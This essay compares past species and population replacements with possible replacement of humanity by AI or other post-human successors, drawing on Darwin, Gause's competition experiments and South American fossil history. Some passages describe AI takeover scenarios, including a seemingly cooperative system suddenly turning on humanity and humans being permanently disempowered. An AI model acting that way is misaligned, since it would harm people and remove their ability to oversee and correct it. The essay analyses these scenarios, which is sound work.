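# Violent or peaceful replacement: what past species and human populations suggest about post-human successors

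## What counts as replacement, and what counts as peaceful

Throughout the history of life, including human history, one group has often come to live where another lived before. The Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into their range, and European colonists took over land where other peoples had lived for thousands of years. Some writers look to this record for hints about how a post-human successor might take humanity's place as the dominant intelligence. The successor could be an artificial intelligence, an uploaded mind (a human mind copied into a computer) or a heavily modified human lineage. These writers disagree about whether the change would be violent, partly because they disagree about facts, such as how often past groups fought, and partly because the words "replacement" and "peaceful" can cover very different events.

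The conflict argument reasons from past cases:

1. When one species or human population took the place of another, the process was usually long and involved conflict.
2. The passage from humanity to a post-human successor would be a transition of the same kind.
3. So we should expect that passage to be long and to involve conflict.

The roboticist Hans Moravec's claim that species almost never survive a meeting with superior competitors belongs to the same family. The gradualist argument replies from the theory of natural selection:

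1. Natural selection works through small differences between types in births and deaths.
2. Change of that sort needs no fighting.
3. So one kind of being can succeed another peacefully.

The conflict argument depends on its second premise, that machines and humans stand to each other as two rival populations do. If that premise is false, we would learn little about machines from even a perfect record of past replacements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tells a fable of sparrows who plan to raise an owl chick as their servant, and the reader is meant to fear for the sparrows. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* grants that this comparison may hold but points to many others, including mutualism, in which each species benefits from the other. The historical record alone cannot settle which comparison is most likely to fit.

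The gradualist argument also depends on its second premise and on the unstated assumption that whatever happens without fighting is peaceful. Its conclusion, that succession *can* be peaceful, is compatible with the claim that we should expect conflict, so both arguments could be sound. To contradict the conflict argument, a gradualist has to say that peaceful succession is likely. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, make a similar claim. They expect machines to displace people through gradual obsolescence, without violence. But the danger they describe is a superintelligence that optimizes the planet's resources with no regard for whether humans exist, and such indifference could starve people just as malice could.

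### Ways for a group to disappear

*Replacement* means that a newcomer group comes to make up all or nearly all of a population where another group lived before, however that happens. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) uses the word differently. Its "replacement doctrine" is the view that AI will take over many of the tasks people now do while human civilization carries on much as before. A society in which machines do most of the work but humans still own the firms and run the state would fit that doctrine, but it would not count as replacement here because its human population would still be in place.

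*Direct violence* is killing or wounding people, or driving them out by force. *Deprivation* is a loss of land, food or income that lowers survival or births without an attack. One often follows the other. Soldiers who expel villagers commit direct violence, and the villagers may then suffer deprivation for decades on worse soil.

*Absorption* happens when a group disappears as a separate group because its members have children with the newcomers. Every member may die of old age. The group ends when its descendants and their neighbours stop treating it as distinct, so the date of its ending depends partly on who does the classifying. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a similar scenario in which AIs and humans live together peacefully for a while and some of them merge into new forms of cyborg life.

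In *succession by descent*, a population changes over generations until its descendants are a different kind, with no outside group taking over. There may be no generation in which parents of the old kind have children of the new kind, just as there is no day on which a child becomes an adult. Technology could make even this picture less clear. If people replaced failing parts of their brains and bodies with artificial ones until nothing organic remained, *Homo sapiens* would end within a lifetime, possibly without a single death. Philosophers would still disagree about whether the same persons remained.

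Strictly speaking, succession by descent is not replacement, because it involves no newcomers. This matters for the gradualist argument because selection can either change a single population from within or shift the balance between two competing populations. Accepting the argument for modified humans, who would be our descendants, does not commit a reader to accepting it for machines built in a factory.

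### Lives, a population, political control

"The end of humanity" can refer to the loss of people's lives, of a distinct population, or of political control, and any one of these can happen without the others. An epidemic may kill half of a people and leave the survivors with their identity and their government. A distinct population can disappear by being absorbed into another without anyone's life being shortened. A people can lose political control while its numbers grow. The landowning aristocracies that dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution lost their dominance over the following century or two, and many individual aristocrats benefited from the change.

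Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw similar distinctions for AI. They separate biological survival, the capacity to sustain a civilization, and meaningful human agency, meaning people's practical ability to set important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. On their account, a large and healthy population could be permanently disempowered, while a catastrophe that killed an enormous number of people might leave survivors able to rebuild. They count control as lost only when people have no realistic means of getting their influence back, which excludes handing decisions to machines or losing influence temporarily.

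Sienicki and Sienicki's scheme has no separate category for absorption, which matters more for comparisons with past human populations than for most AI scenarios. But they do recognize that if descendants or other successors carry a civilization forward, the disappearance of a biological species need not destroy its future potential. They count human extinction as an existential catastrophe only on the assumption that it would also end the prospects they care about, and they accept that anyone who rejects this assumption must explain what continuity consists of.

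The evidence therefore has to match the loss in question. We cannot conclude that a people kept their independence just because most of them survived a conquest, or that they were killed just because they no longer exist.

### Where the missing people went

For any group over any period, simple bookkeeping connects its size to what happened to its members:

change in numbers = births − deaths + net migration − people whose children count as members of the other group

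The change in the old group's size is ΔN = B − D + M − A, where B is births, D is deaths, M is net migration (arrivals minus departures) and A is absorption into the newcomers. To avoid counting anyone twice, we count a person under A once their children belong to the newcomers, and we leave that person's later death out of D.

A group of 1,000 people could fall to 100 if attackers killed 200, disease killed 300, 100 emigrated, the newcomers absorbed 150, and 150 births that would have kept the numbers up never happened.

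Missing births are counted as a shortfall against the births needed to offset ordinary deaths, since a birth that never happened cannot be subtracted from a population. Suppose that 600 members die of old age and other ordinary causes over the period. Offsetting those deaths would take 600 births, but there are only 450. Total deaths are 600 + 200 + 300 = 1,100, and the identity gives 450 − 1,100 − 100 − 150 = −900.

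Quite different histories produce the same fall:

| Source of the loss | Mixed case | Massacre | Nearly bloodless decline | Hunger without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths by violence | 200 | 850 | 10 | 0 |
| Deaths from disease or hunger | 300 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Emigration | 100 | 50 | 140 | 100 |
| Absorption | 150 | 0 | 350 | 50 |
| Births that never happened | 150 | 0 | 400 | 250 |
| Total loss | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
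| Members left | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An archaeologist who finds traces of 1,000 people in one layer of soil and 100 in a later one knows the size of the decline but not how much each cause contributed. To work that out, researchers need separate evidence of the causes, such as wounds on skeletons, signs of epidemic disease, or newcomers' DNA in the later inhabitants. A massacre may leave a mass grave, while a slightly lower birth rate leaves almost no trace, so a list of known cases probably overstates the share of violent ones.

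Even the full set of numbers is not enough to tell which losses were peaceful and which were violent. The 100 emigrants may have left for better land, or they may have fled armed men, which would be direct violence under the definition above. Disease may strike well-fed people by bad luck, or it may kill people whom settlers have already driven off their fields.

The identity also fails to capture two kinds of replacement. The first occurs because replacement is a matter of shares, and a group's share can collapse while its numbers hold steady. If 1,000 original inhabitants remain 1,000 while newcomers multiply to 99,000, the newcomers make up 99 per cent of the population. The second is succession by descent. A lineage can number 1,000 in every generation and end with no members of the original kind, because the census counts changed descendants in the same category as their ancestors.

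### When someone lawfully buys all the farmland

Imagine that AI systems with legal rights, or companies run by them, buy farmland to build data centres and power plants. They pay the market price, every seller agrees willingly, every contract is valid, and they eventually own all the farmland. Food becomes scarce, and most people can't earn enough to buy it. Some starve, some leave, and many decide not to have children. Nobody has used violence, but was the change peaceful?

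Work on actual famines makes the case less far-fetched than it sounds. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the central problem in a famine is often that people lose their legal claims on food, which can happen even while food is available. On his account, most of those who died in the Bengal famine of 1943 lacked the means to obtain food that existed. The London Review of Books' *Poverty and Famines*, a review of his book of that name, explains who is exposed when food prices rise sharply. A sharecropper has some protection because he is paid in food. A labourer has to buy his food, as do a fisherman and a barber, whose access to food depends on the price of what they sell. If all the farmland were sold, almost everyone would be in the barber's position. The sellers would have their money until it ran out, but tenants and farm workers would get nothing from the sale.

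In the terms set out above, this is deprivation without direct violence. If "peaceful" means only that no one used force, it is peaceful despite the hunger. Johan Galtung, a founder of peace research, considers this a reason to reject the narrow meaning. In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969), he objects that if violence is only intentional bodily harm, "highly unacceptable social orders would still be compatible with peace." He defines violence as whatever causes the gap between what people's lives are and what they could be with the knowledge and resources available. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was not violence, because it was probably unavoidable, but the same death is violence once the medicine to prevent it exists. Galtung calls violence personal or direct when an actor does the harm, and structural when the harm comes from the way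 a society distributes resources and power. He counts avoidable starvation as violence whether it comes from a siege or from the organization of the world economy.

By this test the farmland case is violent, because the land could have fed the people who starved. The kind of violence depends on how the land was bought. A single buyer who takes every field, knowing that people will go hungry, acts much like a besieging army. If ten thousand buyers each take one farm, and no single purchase would have caused hunger, the violence is structural. Hunger that Ice Age hunters could not have prevented would not count as violence, but the same hunger in a rich machine economy would. This difference between past and future matters for both arguments.

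Galtung applies his wide definition to literacy as well, so a people less literate than it could have been is also a victim of violence. A word that covers both massacres and poor schools is little help in distinguishing them. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady attacked the notion in his 2008 book *Morality and Political Violence*. *Structural Violence* defends it against each of his criticisms, and the dispute continues. The outcome matters little if writers report direct violence and deprivation separately. It is a mistake, though, for a writer to show only that there was no fighting and then call a replacement peaceful in the wider sense, which also requires the absence of deprivation.

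A gradualist can avoid that trouble by adding to the definition that a peaceful transition must not leave masses of people destitute. This is consistent, but it makes the argument harder. Showing that there would be no fighting is no longer enough, and the gradualist must also show that people would keep enough income, property or public support to live on.

Even the narrow meaning is hard to apply if hungry people walk onto the land and start planting. The owners must then either let them, which defeats much of the purpose of the sale, or have guards remove them by force. The purchase stays free of direct violence only as long as the hungry respect it, and they may respect it partly because they expect guards to remove them otherwise. Galtung treats displaying the means of violence as itself a kind of violence, because it constrains people even when nobody is hit. Whether or not one accepts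 that, a lawful transfer can depend on force that no one has yet had to use.

### Speed is a separate question

A replacement can be fast and peaceful or slow and violent, although both arguments link its pace to its character. The conflict argument's conclusion pairs "long" with "involving conflict", and much of the gradualist argument's appeal comes from the idea that small, slow changes must be gentle. If the women of a group have one surviving child each on average, and there is no migration or intermarriage, each generation is about half the size of the one before. The group falls to a tenth of its size in a little over three generations, or roughly a century, without any violence. If another group's births balance its ordinary deaths, but raiders kill one in every 200 members each year, that group takes about 460 years to shrink as far, entirely because of violence.

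Speed and harm are also independent in forecasts about AI. Within what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine, some writers expect a system that seems cooperative to turn on humanity suddenly, while others expect people to cede control gradually as machines take over economic, political and social functions. Both groups foresee extinction or permanent disempowerment. However, a sudden takeover could in principle leave everyone alive and fed. A slow one would give people more time to notice and change course, but it could still end in hunger, or in force against those who tried to take control back.

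## Replacement by natural selection, and whether gradual means peaceful

Natural selection happens when inherited differences between individuals affect how many offspring they leave. Over many generations, the types that leave more offspring make up a growing share of the population. The gradualist argument starts from the fact that this process does not require two individuals to fight, or even to meet.

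### Struggle without fighting

Charles Darwin used the phrase "struggle for existence" to mean more than combat. In *The Origin of Species* (1859), he told readers that he meant it "in a large and metaphorical sense" that included the dependence of one living thing on another, and success in leaving offspring as well as in staying alive. Two hungry dogs struggle with each other for food in the ordinary sense. Darwin also described a plant at the edge of a desert as struggling against drought, though he admitted that it would be more accurate to say that the plant depends on moisture. Mistletoe struggles with other fruiting plants because they compete for birds to spread their seeds.

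Darwin used wheat as an example of replacement. If a farmer sows several varieties together and resows the mixed seed every year, the variety that best suits the soil, or is naturally the most fertile, will supplant the others within a few years. Suppose this variety starts as half of the mixture and yields twice as much seed per plant as the rest. After seven harvests it outnumbers them by 128 to 1, without any plant having attacked another.

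One strain of bacteria can replace another just as peacefully. Futuyma (2004) describes mutations in *E. coli* that change the activity of an enzyme that digests the sugar lactose. Where lactose is plentiful, bacteria with a more active enzyme divide faster, so their share of the population grows. Futuyma wants biologists to abandon the slogan "survival of the fittest", partly because selection consists of differences in reproduction, not just survival.

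The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson went further in *The Meaning of Evolution* (1949). He argued that a type usually gains its reproductive advantage peacefully, and that struggle is mostly irrelevant. The type may use its food more efficiently, take better care of its young, quarrel less within its own group, or live on something that no other type exploits. Darwin's remark defines a phrase but doesn't address how often the struggle is a literal fight. A gradualist needs a claim about frequency, like Simpson's, to argue that peaceful succession is likely and not just possible.

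Most of the deaths in Darwin's struggle for existence leave no visible corpse, because the dead are seeds, eggs and the very young. He once cleared a plot three feet by two and marked every weed seedling that came up. Of 357, 295 died, mostly eaten by slugs and insects. Readers easily confuse this struggle with battle. *The Survival of the UN-fit*, a creationist work, objects that if Darwin were right, the countryside would be full of competing animals and their corpses.

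### Huxley and Kropotkin

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, took a much darker view of the same process. In an 1888 essay he compared the animal world to a gladiators' show. By 1894, according to the evolutionary biologist George C. Williams in *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, Huxley was arguing that the process of evolution is morally unacceptable and works against humanity's ethical progress. Williams thinks later studies of animals in the wild justify an even harsher verdict.

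Peter Kropotkin, a Russian naturalist and anarchist, answered Huxley in a series of articles that became the book *Mutual Aid* (1902). As a young officer in Siberia in the 1860s, he had looked for bitter competition between animals of the same species, which most Darwinists (though not always Darwin, he noted) considered the main factor in evolution. He did not find it, and at first he thought this was because Siberia had too few animals. But where animals were abundant, he saw them helping one another, as when tens of thousands of fallow deer gathered to cross the Amur ahead of deep snow. When food ran short, the survivors were left weak and unhealthy, so he doubted that species could progress through such periods.

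Kropotkin also complained that where Darwin claimed the struggle is most severe within a species, he gave no example of one between individuals of the same species. He was right about that passage, although elsewhere in the chapter Darwin describes mistletoe seedlings crowding one another on a branch. Animals that never fight can still leave different numbers of young, so Kropotkin's observations are evidence against Huxley's picture of nature more than against natural selection.

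The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *Kropotkin Was No Crackpot* (1988), argues that cooperation can lead to reproductive success, as can victory in battle. He faults Kropotkin for sometimes writing as if selection favoured mutual aid because it benefits a whole species, when in Darwin's theory it has to benefit the individuals who practise it. If deer cross a river together because each is safer in the herd, we have no reason to expect them to leave grass for another species. Likewise, a successor whose members cooperated perfectly with one another might still treat outsiders badly.

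Kropotkin also wanted to draw a political lesson. According to Bartholomew's *Evolution and Ideology*, he believed that human history is continuous with biology, and that people who cooperate without a state are in tune with biology's most fundamental principle. Gould rejects any inference of this kind, because facts about nature cannot settle whether an action is right. Likewise, if a gradualist showed that selection would favour a successor, it would not follow that humans ought to make way for it.

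### How long a small advantage takes

Suppose that two types live in the same place and that their numbers, n₁ and n₂, grow at rates r₁ and r₂ per generation. The selection coefficient, s, is the proportional advantage per generation in surviving offspring of one type over the other. When it is small, it is very nearly the difference between the growth rates:

s = r₁ − r₂

According to what Demetrius and Legendre (2013) call the Malthusian selection principle, this difference determines the outcome of competition. They describe the principle as a mainstay of evolutionary genetics and ecology.

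Let p be the first type's share of the population. The ratio of the first type to the second is then p/(1 − p), and its natural logarithm rises by s every generation. Differentiating that logarithm gives (dp/dt)/[p(1 − p)] = s, or:

dp/dt = s p(1 − p)

This is the logistic equation. The share changes slowly when the favoured type is rare, because few individuals have the advantage, and when it is nearly universal, because few of the other type remain. It changes fastest when it is one half, rising by s/4 per generation.

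When the favoured type goes from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, its ratio to the other type rises from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so this takes about 9.2/s generations.

| Selection coefficient (s) | Generations from 1% to 99% | Years, at 25 to 30 per generation | Largest rise in share in one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9,200 | 230,000 to 276,000 | 0.025 percentage points |
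| 0.01 | 920 | 23,000 to 27,600 | 0.25 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 92 | 2,300 to 2,760 | 2.5 percentage points |

With s = 0.01, the favoured type leaves 101 surviving offspring for every 100 the other type leaves. Over a long human life, the make-up of the population would shift by less than one percentage point, and people without written records could not notice the change. The number of years replacement takes depends on the length of a generation, which could be far shorter for machines that copy themselves.

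The formula assumes that the advantage stays constant, that nobody migrates, and that the population is large. In a group of 100, a type with a 1 per cent share is one individual, who may die childless through bad luck despite any advantage. Drift, the biologists' term for change through chance alone, can outweigh a small advantage.

### The cost of natural selection

Slow selection might seem to cost less than fast selection. In "The Cost of Natural Selection" (1957), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out how many "selective deaths" a population must bear while one gene variant takes the place of another. A simple version of his calculation follows from the logistic equation. In each generation the less favoured type makes up a share 1 − p of the population and loses a fraction s of its potential offspring, so the loss is s(1 − p) of the population. To find the total, we add this up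 over the whole passage:

total loss = ∫ s(1 − p) dt = ∫ dp/p = ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6

If the favoured type starts at one in a hundred, the total loss is about 4.6 times the number of individuals in one generation, whether selection is weak or fairly strong, because the selection coefficient cancels out. Weak selection spreads the same loss over more generations. If the favoured type starts at one in a million, the total rises to about 14 times the number of individuals in one generation.

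But the word "deaths" is misleading, since Haldane's selective deaths include offspring who were never born. If one type of couple raises 99 children for every 100 that another type raises, the missing child counts as one selective death, whether it starved or was never conceived. For a population of a million, a total of 4.6 million selective deaths could consist entirely of births that never happened.

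### Where the advantage comes from

Peaceful and violent causes can produce the same selection coefficient. Suppose newcomers make up 1 per cent of a population that stays at a million people, and have an advantage of s = 0.01. That advantage could come from having slightly larger families, or from killing one in every hundred members of the older group before they have had children. The newcomers' share would rise along the same curve in either case. If the cause were killing, they would kill about 9,900 people in the first generation and about 100 in the last. In total they would kill 4.6 million, an average of 170 to 200 a year for more than 20,000 years.

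Williams, in his work on adaptation, says that selection favours a gene only for its average effectiveness in getting represented in later generations, but that the events that produce this average are "endlessly complex". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* treats selection as a causal theory that identifies which differences between organisms lead them to reproduce at different rates. On this view, a biologist who has measured the selection coefficient, s, still has to find out what produced it.

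Predators can do the killing that lets a favoured type replace its rival. Darwin thought that the number of partridges on an English estate depended mainly on how many predators the gamekeepers destroyed, and less on the food supply. If one variety of partridge hid better from foxes than another, it could take over the estate without fighting its rival, although most of the losing variety would die violently. Darwin also did not think that selection guaranteed peace among humans, since he predicted elsewhere that some peoples would exterminate others.

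A gradualist can accept all this and still rely on Simpson's claim about frequency. Fighting is dangerous even for the winner and takes time that an animal could spend feeding its young, so most advantages should come from something other than violence. This is a good reply for wheat, bacteria and most other forms of life, many of which cannot fight at all. It is weaker for any group that can attack at little risk to itself. It also rests on observations of how organisms behave, not on the theory of selection. To apply it to a post-human successor, a gradualist would have to show that the successor's advantages over humans would come mostly from something other than a greater ability to fight.

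### One lineage or two

The logistic equation can describe a gene spreading through one people or one people displacing another. What happens to the losers is very different.

Suppose a gene variant that protects against malaria spreads through a village. Villagers without the variant marry villagers who have it, and some of their children inherit it. By the time 99 per cent of the village carries the variant, almost everyone may be descended from both people who had it and people who lacked it. The other version of the gene has nearly vanished, but no family has had to die out, and no outside group has replaced the villagers.

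When two groups do not interbreed and total numbers are steady, one group's rise from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of the population means that nearly all of the other group's family lines have ended. Darwin repeats a report that some mountain varieties of sheep will starve out others, so farmers cannot keep them together. This is selection between varieties, and the losing variety leaves no descendants in the winning one.

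Biologists disagree about the levels at which natural selection operates. Gould, in The New York Review of Books, argues that it can operate among genes, organisms, local populations and species, and opposes those who treat the gene as its only unit. If he is right, the displacement of one population by another can itself be natural selection. A gradualist then cannot exclude displacement by saying that selection only changes a population from within.

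The best reply is that one lineage can also replace another without violence. Darwin's wheat varieties were separate lineages, and he attributes a decline of the song-thrush in parts of Scotland to the spread of the missel-thrush without mentioning any fighting. Two lineages may also still interbreed. If genetically modified humans kept having children with everyone else, their genes could spread as the malaria variant does, and the older population would have descendants in the new one.

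Machines could not have children with humans in this way. Even if natural selection acts on AI systems, as the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks expects, their spread at humanity's expense would be one lineage replacing another. The gradualist would then have to rely on bloodless displacement, which is not always harmless. Darwin observed that when one species increases in a region that is already fully stocked, others decrease. If the newcomers increase by using land or food that the older group needs, the older group suffers shortages. Displacement avoids this only if the newcomers live on something else, or if the older group has fewer children for its own reasons.

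### Slow for a population, sudden for a person

A selection coefficient is an average over many individuals and often over many generations. A disadvantage of 1 per cent per generation could mean that every family in a group raises slightly fewer children. It could also mean that the group has no disadvantage for 29 generations and that in the thirtieth an enemy kills 26 per cent of its members before they have children. The effect on the group's share is the same, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times is about 0.74. With generations of 25 to 30 years, there would be one such massacre every 750 to 900 years, and the group's decline would still look smooth on a chart covering 25,000 years.

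Nature often works in this uneven way. Darwin thought that periodic seasons of extreme cold or drought were the most effective checks on numbers, and he estimated that the winter of 1854–55 killed four-fifths of the birds on his own grounds. He ended his chapter on the struggle for existence with the consolation that "the war of nature is not incessant", that no fear is felt, and that death is generally prompt. His own examples make this hard to accept, since sheep that a rival variety starves out do not die promptly. Humans would not be consoled anyway, because they can foresee what is coming and grieve over it.

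The gradualist has a better answer than Darwin's, which is that selection need not add any deaths. In most species the great majority of the young die anyway. If a plant produces a thousand seeds a year and on average one reaches maturity, the other 999 die with or without selection. Selection may change only which seed survives, in which case Haldane's selective deaths add nothing to the total. Where nearly all children survive, as in rich countries today, there are few early deaths for selection to redistribute. But people there differ in how many descendants they leave mainly because they differ in how many children they have, so one type could replace another without shortening anyone's life.

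Replacement through lower birth rates is the most peaceful form natural selection can take, and it is plausible. But whether it is peaceful in the wider sense depends on why people have fewer children. A couple who want three children but can afford to feed only one have suffered deprivation, while a couple who want one and have one have lost nothing, yet both lower their group's share of the population by the same amount.

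## Competition for the same resources

When newcomers use the food or land that an older group needs, the older group may disappear, or both may persist in smaller numbers. Ecologists call the first outcome *competitive exclusion*. Two groups whose numbers depend on the same resources in the same way cannot both persist. Hans Moravec used this idea in a forecast about robots and humans, with the mammals of South America as his main example.

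### Gause's test tubes

In the early 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause studied competition in *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence*, a textbook summary of his results, covers three species. Each reached a stable population when Gause grew it alone. When he grew *P. caudatum* with *P. aurelia*, *P. caudatum* died out, but when he grew it with *P. bursaria*, both survived. *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* fed mainly on floating bacteria, while *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast cells.

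Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that *P. caudatum*, the loser of the textbook experiment, multiplied faster than *P. aurelia* but was less resistant to waste products. They concluded that *P. caudatum* has the advantage if the contest depends on using food quickly, and that *P. aurelia* will replace it if the contest depends on withstanding waste.

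Species can also compete without running short of food. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause describes mixing brewer's yeast with a second yeast, *Schizosaccharomyces kephir*. Both stopped growing when the alcohol they excreted reached a critical concentration, although food remained. Per unit of volume, the second yeast produced about 2.2 times as much alcohol as brewer's yeast, but it held back the growth of brewer's yeast about 3.15 times as much as brewer's yeast held back its own. Gause suspected that other waste products explained the gap. When he let in more air, both figures fell to 1.25, and the two species competed much less fiercely.

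### The Lotka–Volterra equations

Gause described competition with a pair of equations that build on work by the mathematician Vito Volterra. Ecologists now call them the Lotka–Volterra competition equations, after Volterra and Alfred Lotka, who developed the theory further. If species 1 is the resident and species 2 the newcomer, they are:

dN₁/dt = b₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − αN₂)/K₁

dN₂/dt = b₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − βN₁)/K₂

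- N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of residents and newcomers at time t, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which those numbers change.
- b₁ and b₂ are the growth rates per individual when there is plenty of room.
- K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the largest numbers the place can support when each species lives there alone.
- α is the effect of one newcomer on the residents' growth, as a multiple of the effect of one more resident.
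- β is the effect of one resident on the newcomers' growth, as a multiple of the effect of one more newcomer.

The fraction at the end of each equation is the share of places still free. If 600 residents live alone in a space that could hold 1,000, the fraction is 0.4, and they increase at 40 per cent of their maximum rate. Gause explained that α is zero if the two species occupy different *niches*, or ways of making a living. α approaches 1 if they share a niche and use it about equally well. It can be much larger than 1 if each newcomer eats a great deal or pollutes its surroundings, as the second yeast did.

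Suppose both carrying capacities are 1,000, α is 1.2 and β is 0.8. A few newcomers arrive among 1,000 residents. The residents take up 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 of the newcomers' places, which leaves 200 free, so the newcomers increase. Once there are 1,000 newcomers, they take up 1.2 × 1,000 = 1,200 of the residents' places, more than the 1,000 available, so any remaining residents decline. No mixture of the two is stable, because the newcomers are still growing whenever the residents are holding steady, and the residents eventually die out.

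If α and β are both 0.8, each species can increase when it is rare, because 1,000 of the other species leave room for 200 of its own. Both populations then settle where N = 1,000 − 0.8N, so N = 1,000/1.8, or about 556 each. The table shows the results for other values.

| Newcomer's effect on resident (α) | Resident's effect on newcomer (β) | Residents in the end | Newcomers in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
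| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 667 | 667 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 556 | 556 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1,000 or 0 | 0 or 1,000 |

In the last row, each species harms the other more than it harms itself. If their growth rates are equal, the one that starts with more members wins. In the other rows, the growth rates affect only how long the process takes. Newcomers that bred ten times as fast as the residents would still end up at 556 if both effects were 0.8.

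Newcomers can also be superior in that the same place supports more of them. If they can get established, they exclude the residents when their carrying capacity is greater than K₁/α, where K₁ is the residents' carrying capacity and α is the overlap in needs. Suppose K₁ is 1,000. With complete overlap (α = 1), a carrying capacity of 1,001 is enough. The newcomers need more than 1,250 when α = 0.8, and more than 5,000 when α = 0.2. A slight advantage is therefore decisive only between species that need nearly the same things, and residents with different needs may survive even a large advantage.

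When both species end at 556, the residents survive but have lost 44 per cent of their population. Competitive exclusion can also be violent, because α, like the selection coefficient, can have the same value whether newcomers eat the residents' food or kill them.

Competition can also be mild for a long time and then become severe. Gause measured competition by comparing a population's actual growth with its potential growth in unlimited room. When he grew *P. caudatum* alone, the shortfall on the first day was 0.058 individuals for each one the population added. By the fourth day, when the tube was nearly full, the shortfall was almost 62 for each one added.

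### Moravec's marsupials

In his book *Robot* (1998), Moravec wrote that biological species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage at length in his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Moravec's evidence came from South America, which he said was once home to marsupials (mammals that raise their young in a pouch), including counterparts of rats, deer and tigers. Then the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continent to North America. According to Moravec, northern placental mammals, whose young develop in the womb for longer, had slightly better metabolisms and reproductive and nervous systems, and they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials in only a few thousand years.

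The general claim is true by definition if a "superior competitor" is whichever species survives. To test it, we need a way to measure superiority before the contest is over. Moravec offers one by listing the advantages he thinks placentals had. His reasoning would work if northern and southern mammals had nearly identical needs, because a slight advantage would then have been enough to decide the outcome. But palaeontologists now describe a very different history.

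In the Great American Biotic Interchange, animals migrated between North and South America. *In the Wake of Invasion* dates the arrival of ground sloths in North America to about 9 million years ago. Procyonids, members of the raccoon family, reached South America about 7.3 million years ago. The isthmus joining the continents was complete by around 3.5 million years ago, and the main waves of migration began about 2.7 million years ago. *The Great American Biotic Interchange revisited* describes migration in a series of pulses that followed changes in sea level and climate.

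Some southern mammals lived alongside the northern ones for most of that time. *Toxodon*, a heavy grazing animal, and *Macrauchenia*, which looked something like a camel, belonged to old South American groups that shared the continent with northern immigrants for more than two and a half million years. According to *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models*, both animals died out only about 12,900 to 11,700 years ago, and researchers mainly blame humans, climate change or both. Opossums, which are marsupials, still live across South America, and one species has spread as far north as Canada.

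Moravec's timescale could still be right for particular places. Palaeontologists can rarely distinguish a thousand years from a hundred thousand in fossils of this age, so a northern species might have quickly displaced a southern one from a valley without the fossils showing how fast it happened. But the fossils do rule out northern species displacing southern ones across the whole continent within a few thousand years of the land bridge forming.

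### Why the north seemed to win

Moravec was right that the exchange was lopsided. *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry* (Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) reports that 45 per cent of South America's living mammal genera (groups of closely related species) descend from northern immigrants. In North America, excluding Central America, only 10 per cent descend from southern ones.

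Carrillo and his co-authors tested four explanations, more than one of which could be true:

1. Northern mammals moved south at a higher rate than southern mammals moved north.
2. Northern immigrants gave rise to more new genera after they arrived.
3. More of the native southern mammals died out.
4. The rates of movement were similar, but North America had more genera that could move.

The researchers analysed 19,878 fossil finds, 16,859 from North America and 3,019 from South America. A simple count would be misleading because of this imbalance, so they used statistical models to estimate how likely a genus is to leave a known fossil. They then worked out how often genera appeared, died out and crossed to the other continent.

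The first two explanations failed. The rates of movement in the two directions were about the same, and immigrants did not diversify significantly faster in the south than in the north. Extinction explained the difference. Between the late Miocene (11.6 to 5.3 million years ago) and the Pliocene (5.3 to 2.6 million years ago), the number of native genera fell by 52 per cent in South America and by 25 per cent in North America. During the Pliocene, native genera died out nearly 1.8 times as fast in the south. By the peak of the exchange, South America had half as many native genera as North America, so fewer were available to move north. The fourth explanation was therefore partly a result of the third.

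This finding does not show what killed the southern mammals. If northern species had outcompeted them for food, their extinction rate would also have been high. But most of the Pliocene came before the main waves of migration, and other causes are possible. Most of the Pliocene fossils come from southern South America, especially the Pampas of Argentina, where 37 per cent of genera and 53 per cent of species vanished about 3.3 million years ago. Those losses appear just above a layer marking a meteorite impact, and the climate was also growing cooler and drier. Few fossils are known from the tropics, where the losses may have been smaller.

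The 52 per cent figure for the fall is also less certain than it looks. About half of the native genera known from late Miocene South America come from one rich set of rocks in Argentina that palaeontologists have searched for more than a century. Carrillo and colleagues correct for uneven searching, but they accept that it could still account for some of the earlier peak. In *QnAs with Juan Carrillo*, an interview with the science writer Beth Azar, Carrillo called the old story of less competitive southern mammals oversimplified. He suggested that the cause was likely a combination of climate, new predators and imported diseases.

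### Predators that never met their rivals

Researchers have most directly tested the part of Moravec's story about South America's "pouched tigers". These were the sparassodonts, close relatives of marsupials. The group included fox-like hunters and the sabre-toothed *Thylacosmilus*, which weighed about 120 kilograms. The sparassodonts disappeared, and northern cats and dogs later filled similar roles as predators, which looks like a clear case of competitive exclusion.

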